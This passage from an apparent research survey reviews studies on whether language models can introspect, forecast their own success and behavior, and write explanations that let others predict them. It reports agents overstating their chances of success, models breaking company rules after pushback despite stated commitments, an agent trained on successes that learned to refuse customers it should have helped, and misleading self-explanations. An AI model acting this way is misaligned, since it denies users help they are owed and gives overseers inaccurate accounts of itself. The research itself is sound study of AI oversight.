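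On grammar questions, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched its twin's. The correlations were all weak, at most 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, included nonsense sentences and random word sequences so that a shared correct answer could not make all models look alike. It gave the same result. After adjusting for how similar the models were, Song and colleagues found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself.

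That adjustment can't settle the matter alone. If a model's answers were a noisy readout of its own probabilities, their correlation with another model's probabilities would equal their correlation with its own, multiplied by the similarity of the two models. The model itself, with a similarity of 1, would fall on the same line as the others, so the test would find no extra advantage even though the readout was real. The stronger evidence against self-knowledge is that the correlation on grammar questions was only about 0.03 lower for unrelated models. After the adjustment, unrelated models came out 0.05 above the model itself, whereas a pure readout would have put them level. The comparison with the twins is weaker evidence, because their probabilities were so similar that self-knowledge could have made little difference.

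The two studies could both be right about their own settings, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models judge whether a sentence came from a high or a low temperature setting. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

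In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated the cross-training test on questions closer to practical use. Their automated system finds odd behavior, edits the prompt and measures the effect. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained to predict whether such an edit would change their own behavior improved substantially and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, they predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves.

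Both of those models are small, and Binder and colleagues also found almost no advantage in their weakest model. The type of question may matter too. An outsider can't tell from a prompt which word Llama will choose next when several are equally sensible, but can reason about whether a misleading parameter name caused a mistake. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues found a self-advantage even in predicting the effect of hints, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that training a model to explain itself took much less data than training another model to explain it.

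Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts part of each position. In Lindsey's view, models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but this doesn't require awareness of their own processing. Lindsey calls the ability to say "given X, I would do Y" self-modeling and reserves "introspection" for reports on internal states. To count as introspection, a report must be accurate, depend causally on the state, and not be something the model could infer from its own earlier output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just an impulse to say a word.

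Lindsey tested introspection by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's computation and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time with the best settings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows self-monitoring. In their tests, four open models often reported an injection when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them toward a concept. This suggests that the models detect something unusual without identifying its source.

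### An experiment that would separate the readings

Combining the training of Binder and colleagues with the twins of Song and colleagues would give a better test of privileged access:

1. Take two models that differ only in their random starting numbers, and train one of them to predict itself.
2. Measure its behavior again, since the training may have changed it, and train the twin on the same number of examples of this new behavior.
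3. Test both on new prompts where repeated runs show that the twins behave differently.
4. Repeat with the roles reversed, in case one twin is simply the better forecaster.

If models predict themselves by running their own computation, each should forecast its own behavior better than its twin does, because the twin's simulation would produce the wrong answer on these prompts. If both models rely on the training examples and on what they have in common, they should forecast equally well. The log score suits this comparison because it measures, in bits, the information the self-forecaster has that its twin lacks.

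A win would show privileged access but not introspection in Lindsey's sense. Singh and colleagues point out that a model simulating its own answer has privileged access without representing anything about its own states. They argue that telling the two apart will ultimately require evidence about the network's internal organization. Someone who only wants to forecast an agent's behavior well doesn't need to settle that question.

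### Misjudging a counterfactual decision

Researchers can also ask a model what it would have decided if it had known less. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. It varied the person's race and gender, and also ran each case with both removed. It measured each answer in logits, here the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no".

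| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B: distance from the blinded answer | GPT-4.1: distance from the blinded answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Imagine having seen only a redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Estimate your decision had you not known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The first row is a baseline forecast that the model would have given the same answer without the information. The model's own estimates had about four times the baseline's error for Qwen and more than twice its error for GPT-4.1. The estimates shifted toward "yes", particularly in cases where the blinded model leaned toward "no".

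These distances show that the models misjudged the strength of their own leanings, but not how many decisions changed. A gap of 5.46 logits separates a 6% chance of "yes" from a 94% chance, but it also separates 99% from 99.996%, a difference that would rarely matter to a loan applicant.

Unlike a human judge, an AI model can send the redacted case to a fresh copy of itself. If the redaction is complete, the copy's answer is the blinded decision, so the model doesn't need to forecast it. When Christian and Mazor gave models this tool and asked them to estimate their blinded decisions, GPT-4.1 used it in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. Many of Qwen's requests still contained gendered pronouns. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to run a copy of the agent on a copy of the folder.

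### Commitments that every model makes

Companies that replace the model behind an agent often assume the agent will keep following the same rules. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated commitment predicts whether it will follow the rules. They asked three open models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure. Then they presented a specific case and pushed back against the model's decision. A separate model graded the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final decision complied with the rules.

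All 5,760 runs scored at least 4 for commitment, but in the main condition the three models broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs after the pushback. This mismatch is often called the say-do gap. As a forecast, the commitment has no resolution, because runs that end in a violation get the same rating as runs that don't.

If we read the commitment as a 100% forecast of compliance, GLM-5.3-Flash, the model with the most violations, gets a Brier score of 0.062. That seems very good, but always forecasting the model's actual compliance rate of 93.8% would score slightly better, at 0.058. The log score of the 100% forecast is infinite because the model sometimes failed to comply.

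Giving Gemma 4 31B a written persona that stressed compliance and included invented memories of resisting pressure raised its compliance from 91.2% to 97.1%, but its commitment rating was at the ceiling with or without the persona. The three models' average ratings (4.90, 4.94 and 4.98) fall in the same order as their compliance, but this would happen by chance one time in six. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific question might have produced more varied answers. If a model is asked "how would you handle pressure?" before it sees the case, its answer can't show which cases are risky.

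Other kinds of statement can be much more informative. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to assess probabilities and, separately, to make decisions that should depend on them. For highly capable models, a statistical model built from the stated probabilities explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the decisions. The statistical model makes the forecast, so the AI model doesn't have to predict or promise anything about itself. A coding agent's answer to "how likely is it that this file is the only copy?" may therefore predict a deletion better than its answer to "would you ever delete an important file?"

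### Training agents to forecast their next actions

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, train an agent to forecast its next several actions. While the agent learns a task by trial and error, the same network also learns to write out the actions that followed each point in its successful runs. The agent makes no forecasts when it is used after training.

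The method is meant to improve performance, and the paper reports task success, not forecast accuracy. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated elementary science experiments, success rose from 64.5% to 72.5%. Forecasting the current action and the next two worked best. Looking four actions ahead worked slightly less well because later actions depend more on what the agent observes in between.

Since training uses only successful runs, a perfectly trained forecaster would give the probability of each action given that the run succeeds, rather than how often the agent takes that action. Suppose an agent opens file A in 60% of runs and file B in 40%, and succeeds in 20% of the runs with A and 80% of the runs with B. Successful runs with A then make up 12% of all runs, and successful runs with B make up 32%. The forecaster would therefore give A a probability of 12/44, or 27%, instead of 60%. As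 a forecast of behavior, this scores an average of 0.34 bits worse than the true probabilities, but it is still useful as advice because it favors the better action.

Yu and colleagues tested that use with a separate forecaster. An agent trained without forecasting proposed eight actions, and the forecaster's predictions from earlier steps helped choose among them. This raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.0% partway through training. The forecaster didn't help an agent that had already learned to forecast, which suggests that this agent had absorbed the same information.

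Learning only from successes can also make an agent worse. In a test of airline customer service, it lowered an agent's success rate from 26.2% to 16.2%. Requests that called for a refusal were by far the easiest to get right, so most of the successful runs were refusals, and the agent learned to refuse customers it should have helped.

### Predicting one's own success

An agent's forecast of whether it will succeed helps a user decide whether to let it start. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models, before they attempted each of 1,140 coding tasks, for the probability that they would solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Anthropic's models became less overconfident as they became more capable, but OpenAI's and Meta's showed no such trend.

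Agents can be extremely overconfident on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. An agent that predicted 77% for every task would have a Brier score of 0.47, almost twice the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. Forecasts made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterward, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Reviewing agents that were told to look for bugs made the best-calibrated forecasts.

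Newer models still overestimate their own success. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' predicted and actual success on tasks in a computer terminal. The predictions were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their predictions, but their actual success fell by more.

Agents' confidence is still unreliable once the work is under way. Halfway through long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The calibration error was 0.463, almost exactly the difference between those two averages, which implies that the agents were overconfident at practically every level of stated confidence. Someone with a record of past runs could correct such a consistent bias, but confidence early in a run did little to distinguish runs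 that would succeed from those that would fail.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the ideal confidence at each step as the probability that the whole run will succeed, given everything so far. The probability that the current step is correct would be less useful, because long tasks usually have many valid routes. The paper also warns against pooling all steps of all tasks into one score, because an agent can then appear to foresee its own failure when it only recognizes hard tasks or notices that a run has gone on for a long time. A fairer test compares runs of the same task at the same stage.

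An agent's internal activations may contain more information about its chances of success than its output does. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) used activations to predict success in nine combinations of model and environment. In all nine, a method based on activations had the best Brier score and best separated successes from failures, ahead of methods that used only the probabilities of the words the agent wrote. A separate program read the activations and made the forecasts, so the result doesn't show that the agent could report the same information if asked.

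## Whether a model's explanations help others predict it

A model that forecasts its own behavior poorly may still write explanations that help someone else forecast it. An explanation can be useful even when the behavior it describes is foolish. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated policy is to refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the model does follow this policy, a reader can predict which harmless requests it will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

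### The two-phase test

Counterfactual simulatability is how accurately an observer can predict the target's answers to altered versions of a question. Researchers usually measure what an explanation adds to it in two phases:

1. The target answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees the question, the answer and a related question, and guesses how the target will answer the related one.
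3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
4. The target answers the related question, and the researchers compare the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation.

Without a first guess made before the predictor sees the explanation, the test would credit the explanation with whatever the predictor could have worked out from the answer alone. The predictor also has to guess the target's answer rather than the correct one. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes this instruction explicitly in its prompt.

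*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, gives an example of explanations helping other models predict a model's answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's emphasized low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. A related question described the same woman, but with a higher degree and three to five years at the company. This time GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictor models predicted both answers correctly when they read the explanation from the model they were predicting, and got both wrong when they read the other model's explanation.

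### Eighteen targets and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 targets, from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to leading models of early 2026. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, from which the target predicts outcomes such as heart disease, income or whether an employee will leave. The two questions in each of these pairs use real records that differ in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars.

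The researchers averaged accuracy over the five predictors and calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. The NSG is a skill score in which the loss is the error rate and the baseline is the same predictor without the explanations.

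Every target's explanations helped the predictors on average, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table lists ten of the targets, and its last column shows the share of cases in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
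| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models explain themselves worst, but there is no clear trend beyond a modest size. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG.

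Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column "highly misleading". In one, a car could hit a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier, and their explanation was that a car should not actively steer into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve. The label "highly misleading" is too strong for some of the cases, because the count includes those in which the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

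NSG also differed greatly between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions clearly worse (an NSG of −30.4%).

### Where the improvement comes from

Part of the gain comes from the predictors less often expecting a change that didn't happen. When the target kept its original answer, they wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation, and in 12% to 20% with it. For each of the five predictors, this improvement is larger than its improvement over all pairs. The explanations must therefore have helped less on the pairs where the target did change its answer, which are often the ones a user most wants to predict. A predictor that always expects the same answer would be a useful extra baseline, because it would never wrongly expect a change.

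Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the target's answers vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues reran two targets many times to estimate the NSG of a predictor that always knows the target's most likely answer. Their estimates were 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations therefore removed about 46% of the avoidable errors for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

Explanations helped the stronger predictors less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and made 23% to 24% fewer errors with them. The three weaker predictors, which were right 65% to 68% of the time without explanations, made 33% to 36% fewer errors.

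### A model's own explanation or someone else's

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a target's own explanations help a predictor more than another model's. They replaced each target's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. They used the top three models of each family. The targets' own explanations helped more in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. The advantage ranged from 1.7 points of NSG for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%) to 4.3 points for GPT-5 (35.9% against 31.7%), with differences calculated before rounding.

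The targets' own explanations improved predictors' accuracy by only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more than outsiders' explanations did, though the difference is statistically solid. Outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the targets' own. So predictors mostly learn from an explanation how a capable model would think about the case.

The design rules out better writing by the target as the only reason self-explanations help more, because explanations from stronger writers helped less. It also keeps the original answer the same. Access to a private reasoning trace is probably not the whole cause either. The Gemma models have no such trace, and with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations of themselves still helped more than the explanations each wrote for the other.

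But the outside model was explaining its own answer, not the target's. If the two models agree about the saleswoman for different reasons, the outside model's explanation gives the wrong reasons, even if that model is good at explaining others. A model that consistently puts weight on job tenure will mention tenure in its explanations and change its answer when tenure changes, even if it has no view of its own workings. Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged self-knowledge, which is a subject of wider dispute, but their test can't distinguish such knowledge from this consistency. A fairer comparison would have the outside model study a sample of the target's past decisions before explaining the target's answer. Using explanations from a nearly identical model would be an even harder test.

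Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar split between general and model-specific information in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then used GPT-5 mini to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Predictions improved most when GPT-5 mini was given the model's own step-by-step reasoning, but reasoning from the other two models gave on average 87% to 94% of that improvement.

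### Feature attributions and written rationales

Hong and Roth also compared the targets' own written rationales with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. Their software altered pieces of the passage, measured how each change affected the answer, and put the most influential piece into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on...". The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

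| Explanation | Gain across the three targets (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Target's reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Target's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The selected evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

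A fluent justification thus helped much less than mechanically quoting the most influential sentence. The choice of sentence mattered, since for Llama 3 8B the most influential sentence gave a gain of 16.9 points and a randomly chosen one gave 4.5.

These gains may overstate how much the explanations reveal about the targets. The judge's prompts, as printed in the paper, don't contain the passage, so an explanation that quotes it could help just by supplying the facts needed to answer the next question. That would also explain why random sentences helped. The result for sentences also depends heavily on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5 mini, the gain from sentences for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from reasoning was still 17.9.

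The findings conflict on which kind of self-written explanation is best. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful than the models' private reasoning, which was over five times as long. The target models in Hong and Roth's study wrote only about 33 words of reasoning. Length may explain the conflict, since a predictor may have trouble finding the decisive point in 700 words, but no study has varied length alone.

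### Human readers and model judges

People seem to gain much less than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the same two researchers asked 28 volunteers to guess GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw explanations, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 700 guesses per phase. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

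The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, and hurt when they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

The same study reports that explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weak model judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for a stronger one, GPT-4.1. But unlike the volunteers, these judges could decline to guess, and the researchers counted a refusal as an error. For one set of questions, explanations raised the weak judge's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%. The share of questions it answered rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If each refusal had counted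 as half right, like a coin flip, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

All three studies find that explanations improve models' predictions on average. Weaker predictors gained more than stronger ones in the tests by Mayne and colleagues and in the study with volunteers. There is still little evidence that explanations help people predict a model's behavior.

### How researchers choose the related questions

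In the study with volunteers, the type of follow-up question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, volunteers were right 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it changed an assumption behind the original question, as in "If there were no king of France but a president instead...". When GPT-4.1 was the judge, GPT-4's explanations added only one or two points on follow-ups that spelled out a relevant fact, because GPT-4.1 already predicted over 80% of those answers correctly.

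Mayne and colleagues also found that the NSG of Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ between the two questions. If the questions are too different, the predictor also has to guess the target's knowledge of things the explanation doesn't cover. In a test on social stereotypes, where a language model wrote the related questions, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main test. The change of subject may account for some of that drop.

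Hase and Potts (2026) deliberately chose hard questions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They kept only related questions on which the predictor and the target disagreed about the correct answer, so that the predictor could not succeed just by giving its own answer. They then trained targets to write reasoning that made the targets' answers easier to predict. The training improved predictions on these questions by about 2 points, compared with 35 points on a similar measure when the related question removed a hint planted in the original.

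Karvonen and colleagues tested whether predictors could tell if an edit to a real conversation would change the target's behavior. Even the edits that made no difference were plausible, because an investigating model had selected them for testing. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the conversation, assigned a higher probability to an edit that changed the behavior than to one that didn't 81% of the time. Three tools that describe a target's activations did not improve on this. The researchers also trained targets to explain their behavior. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

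A developer who wants to know whether a coding agent's explanations are useful should test them on the folders its users will open next. Testing them on a copy of the original folder with one file renamed would probably overstate their usefulness.

### What a log score would add

These studies score guesses rather than probabilities. Even Karvonen and colleagues, whose predictors state probabilities, report only accuracy and how well the predictors rank the cases. Neither measure would change if a predictor moved all its probabilities closer to 50% without changing their order.

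When a predictor gives probabilities, the value of an explanation can be measured in bits. If the predictor gave the target's actual answer a probability of f without the explanation and g with it, the explanation was worth log₂(g/f) bits. The average over many questions is the improvement in log score. An explanation that raises the probability of the actual answer from 55% to 90% is worth 0.71 bits, but it doesn't change accuracy, because both predictions count as correct.

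A log score would also penalize false confidence. Suppose the volunteers had stated 70% for every guess without explanations and 90% with them. At the accuracies they achieved, their log score would have worsened from 0.99 to 1.31 bits, which is worse than saying 50% every time. These percentages are invented, but the volunteers' confidence did rise by a large amount, and that rise looks harmless if only accuracy is measured.

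Accuracy also doesn't reflect the value of an explanation in which the target admits it has no firm preference. In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked a case arbitrarily. Mayne and colleagues note that their method can't determine whether such an explanation is faithful. Suppose the target really does choose each option half the time. One reader believes the explanation and assigns each option 50%, while another doesn't see it and assigns 80% to the target's earlier answer. Both will be right half the time, but the first will have an average log loss of 1 bit and the second 1.32 bits.

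The normalized gain is also too sensitive to a few predictions when accuracy without explanations is already high, because its denominator is then small. In a test with 500 pairs, a predictor with 70% accuracy makes 150 errors, so correcting five of them gives an NSG of 3.3%. At 97% accuracy there are only 15 errors, so correcting five gives 33%, and making five new ones gives −33%. The measure also has no lower limit. A fall from 97% to 90% gives −233%, so one such dataset could dominate an average of NSG values. Mayne and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the accuracies before dividing.

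When misbehavior is rare, accuracy is always high even without explanations. If an agent deletes files without asking in 2% of jobs, predicting that it never will is right 98% of the time. Suppose the agent's explanations let a reader pick out a tenth of the jobs, and the agent deletes files without asking in 20% of those and in none of the others. The best guess for every job is still that it won't, so accuracy stays at 98% and the NSG is zero. But the best possible log score improves from 0.14 to 0.07 bits per job, and the reader knows which jobs to supervise.

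## Forecasters that learn from watching the target model

An observer can also learn from a record of what the target did in earlier situations, without using its explanations. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), which predates today's language models, describes a network that learned to model other agents in small grid worlds, whether they moved at random, followed a fixed algorithm or had learned by trial and error. The network also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which an observer has to recognize that someone else holds a false belief.

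### Training on a target's reruns

Levy and colleagues call their version a Behavior Forecaster. It uses one finished run of the target to forecast rerun consistency (how often a rerun gives the same answer) and counterfactual sensitivity (the effect of cutting part of the prompt). Its training labels are based on ten runs of each version of the prompt.

The researchers ran the main target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on three sets of problems. In FEVEROUS, the task is to decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim. In RuleTaker, it is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of made-up facts and rules. TreeCut consists of math word problems, some of which can't be solved from the information given. To measure sensitivity to the prompt, the researchers removed one piece of evidence, one statement or one paragraph at a time.

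The forecaster starts as a copy of the target. The researchers replace the part that picks the next word with a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, then train the whole model. A language model processes text from left to right, so it reaches the prompt before it has seen the reasoning or the answer. To predict the effect of cutting part of the prompt, Levy and colleagues therefore add a second copy of the prompt after the answer, and the forecaster scores each part of that copy.

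A trained forecaster processes a run in a single pass, using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would need to read and reason through it. Most of the computation goes into labeling the problems beforehand. The test problems have 58 removable parts on average. If the other problems are similar, labeling all 5,628 took more than three million runs of OLMo.

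### Specialist against stronger readers

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs, including the reasoning, and made the same forecasts without training or worked examples. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure only how well the order of the forecasts matches the true order.

| Target and question | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, effect of a cut | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
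| OLMo-3-7B-Think, reruns | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, effect of a cut | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, reruns | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

The two readers did worse than the specialist even though they are far more capable. But both targets are small models, so these results don't show whether a specialist can forecast a target more capable than itself.

The forecaster's lead varies widely. On cuts to OLMo's prompts, it beat Opus by only 0.041, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.068. On reruns, it was far ahead overall, but Opus did slightly better on FEVEROUS (0.607 against 0.580). Most of the gap on reruns came from RuleTaker, where the forecaster scored 0.627, GPT-5.4 0.245 and Opus 0.069. All scores on TreeCut were low, and the forecaster's 0.140 was the highest.

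The instructions may also have hurt the readers' performance on the question about cuts. They told the readers to answer 0 if the original answer would still be more likely than a different one. If a cut lowers an answer's frequency from 100% to 60%, a reader following that instruction should answer 0, but the label is 0.4.

OLMo did badly when the researchers asked it to read its own runs, scoring at most 0.226 on cuts and 0.159 on reruns. A copy of OLMo did far better after training on OLMo's record.

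### Why a good ranking can be a bad forecast

Rank correlation measures how well a forecaster orders cases and ignores calibration. Suppose a coding agent asked before deleting each of three folders, and would ask again in 30%, 60% and 90% of reruns respectively. A forecaster who says 97%, 98% and 99% gets a Spearman correlation of 1, but the mean squared error of those forecasts is 0.20, compared with 0.06 for someone who says 60% every time. Pearson correlation, which Levy and colleagues also report, is 1 here too, because the forecasts rise in equal steps, as the true rates do.

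Their forecasters may well be better calibrated than this, since they were trained with proper losses (squared error on reruns and a version of the log score on cuts). But the paper reports only correlations, so a user who wants to accept answers with a more than 90% chance of recurring would first have to check how often answers with a 90% forecast actually recur.

The difference matters in a related study by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. The question there is whether further training on a given dataset will make a model noticeably worse in a particular way, such as more inclined to flatter users. The best method fits a simple statistical formula, a logistic regression, to the outcomes of past training runs. It uses four signals:

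- how often that failure appeared in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model toward the failure, as rated by an AI reader
- how strongly it pushes toward any kind of misbehavior
- how often the model already misbehaved in this way before the training

The researchers also gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for a probability. It ranked a case where the failure appeared above one where it didn't 78.5% of the time, almost as often as the formula (80.1%). Without the numbers, the best frontier model did so 65.3% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score was 0.206, worse than the formula's 0.134. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, and a forecaster who answered 22% every time would also have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol, with a score of about 0.172.

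### What the forecaster needs

Levy and colleagues also trained versions of the OLMo forecaster with parts missing.

| Version | Effect of a cut | Reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| Without the reasoning text | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Random starting weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Frozen copy of OLMo, training only the added network | 0.245 | 0.475 |

Removing the reasoning text hurt the forecaster substantially on reruns but lowered its score on cuts by only 0.009, although the paper concludes that the loss is substantial on both tasks. Leaving out the second copy of the prompt lowered the cuts score much more, to 0.578. Without the reasoning, the forecaster still scored higher on cuts than GPT-5.4 and Opus did with it. So its advantage on cuts seems to come mainly from having learned how OLMo reacts to these kinds of problems, and hardly at all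 from anything hidden in the reasoning.

The version with random starting weights knew no language before training and learned from only 3,825 problems, yet on reruns it scored well above both frontier readers. Part of that score may reflect differences between datasets. If OLMo's answers are steadier on one dataset than on another, a forecaster that recognizes the dataset and predicts its average will get a positive correlation when the researchers pool all three. Levy and colleagues don't report how well such a forecaster would score. Differences between datasets can't explain the complete forecaster's 0.627 on RuleTaker, though, because that figure comes from a single dataset.

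They conclude that a forecaster must start from the target's weights to perform well, but they compare those weights only with random ones. Starting from a similar model by another developer might have worked just as well. Without that comparison, the result gives little evidence about whether a copy of the target has privileged access to the target's behavior.

### Unfamiliar problems

A forecaster trained on three of the four parts of FEVEROUS also beat both readers on the fourth, which covers numerical claims. It scored 0.565 on cuts, compared with 0.463 for Opus, and 0.311 on reruns, compared with 0.223 for GPT-5.4. A harder test was to train on two datasets and forecast on the third. The table compares those results with the frontier readers' scores on the same datasets.

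| Question and unfamiliar dataset | No training on it | After further training on it | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts, FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.574 |
| Cuts, RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| Cuts, TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.775 |
| Reruns, FEVEROUS | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| Reruns, RuleTaker | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| Reruns, TreeCut | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

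Before training on the new dataset, the forecaster did worse than both readers in five of the six rows. After about 600 more training steps, it did better than both in five of the six. The forecaster's advantage therefore depends on having seen the target do this kind of problem, and general ability matters more when it hasn't.

Training a forecaster on one question can help it with another. Levy and colleagues took the forecaster for cuts and trained it further to predict whether OLMo would have answered differently without a hint in the user's prompt. It scored 0.800, compared with 0.768 for Opus and 0.732 for a forecaster trained only on hints. The test used only 122 source problems, so the small lead over Opus could be due to chance.

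### Predicting a stranger in a negotiation

A Behavior Forecaster needs thousands of labeled problems from its target, but someone negotiating with an unfamiliar agent may have seen it only a few times. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests forecasts based on 0 to 16 past games. In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value with each round. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item. The agents send each other messages along with their offers, and the forecaster predicts either whether an agent will accept the current offer or what it will propose next.

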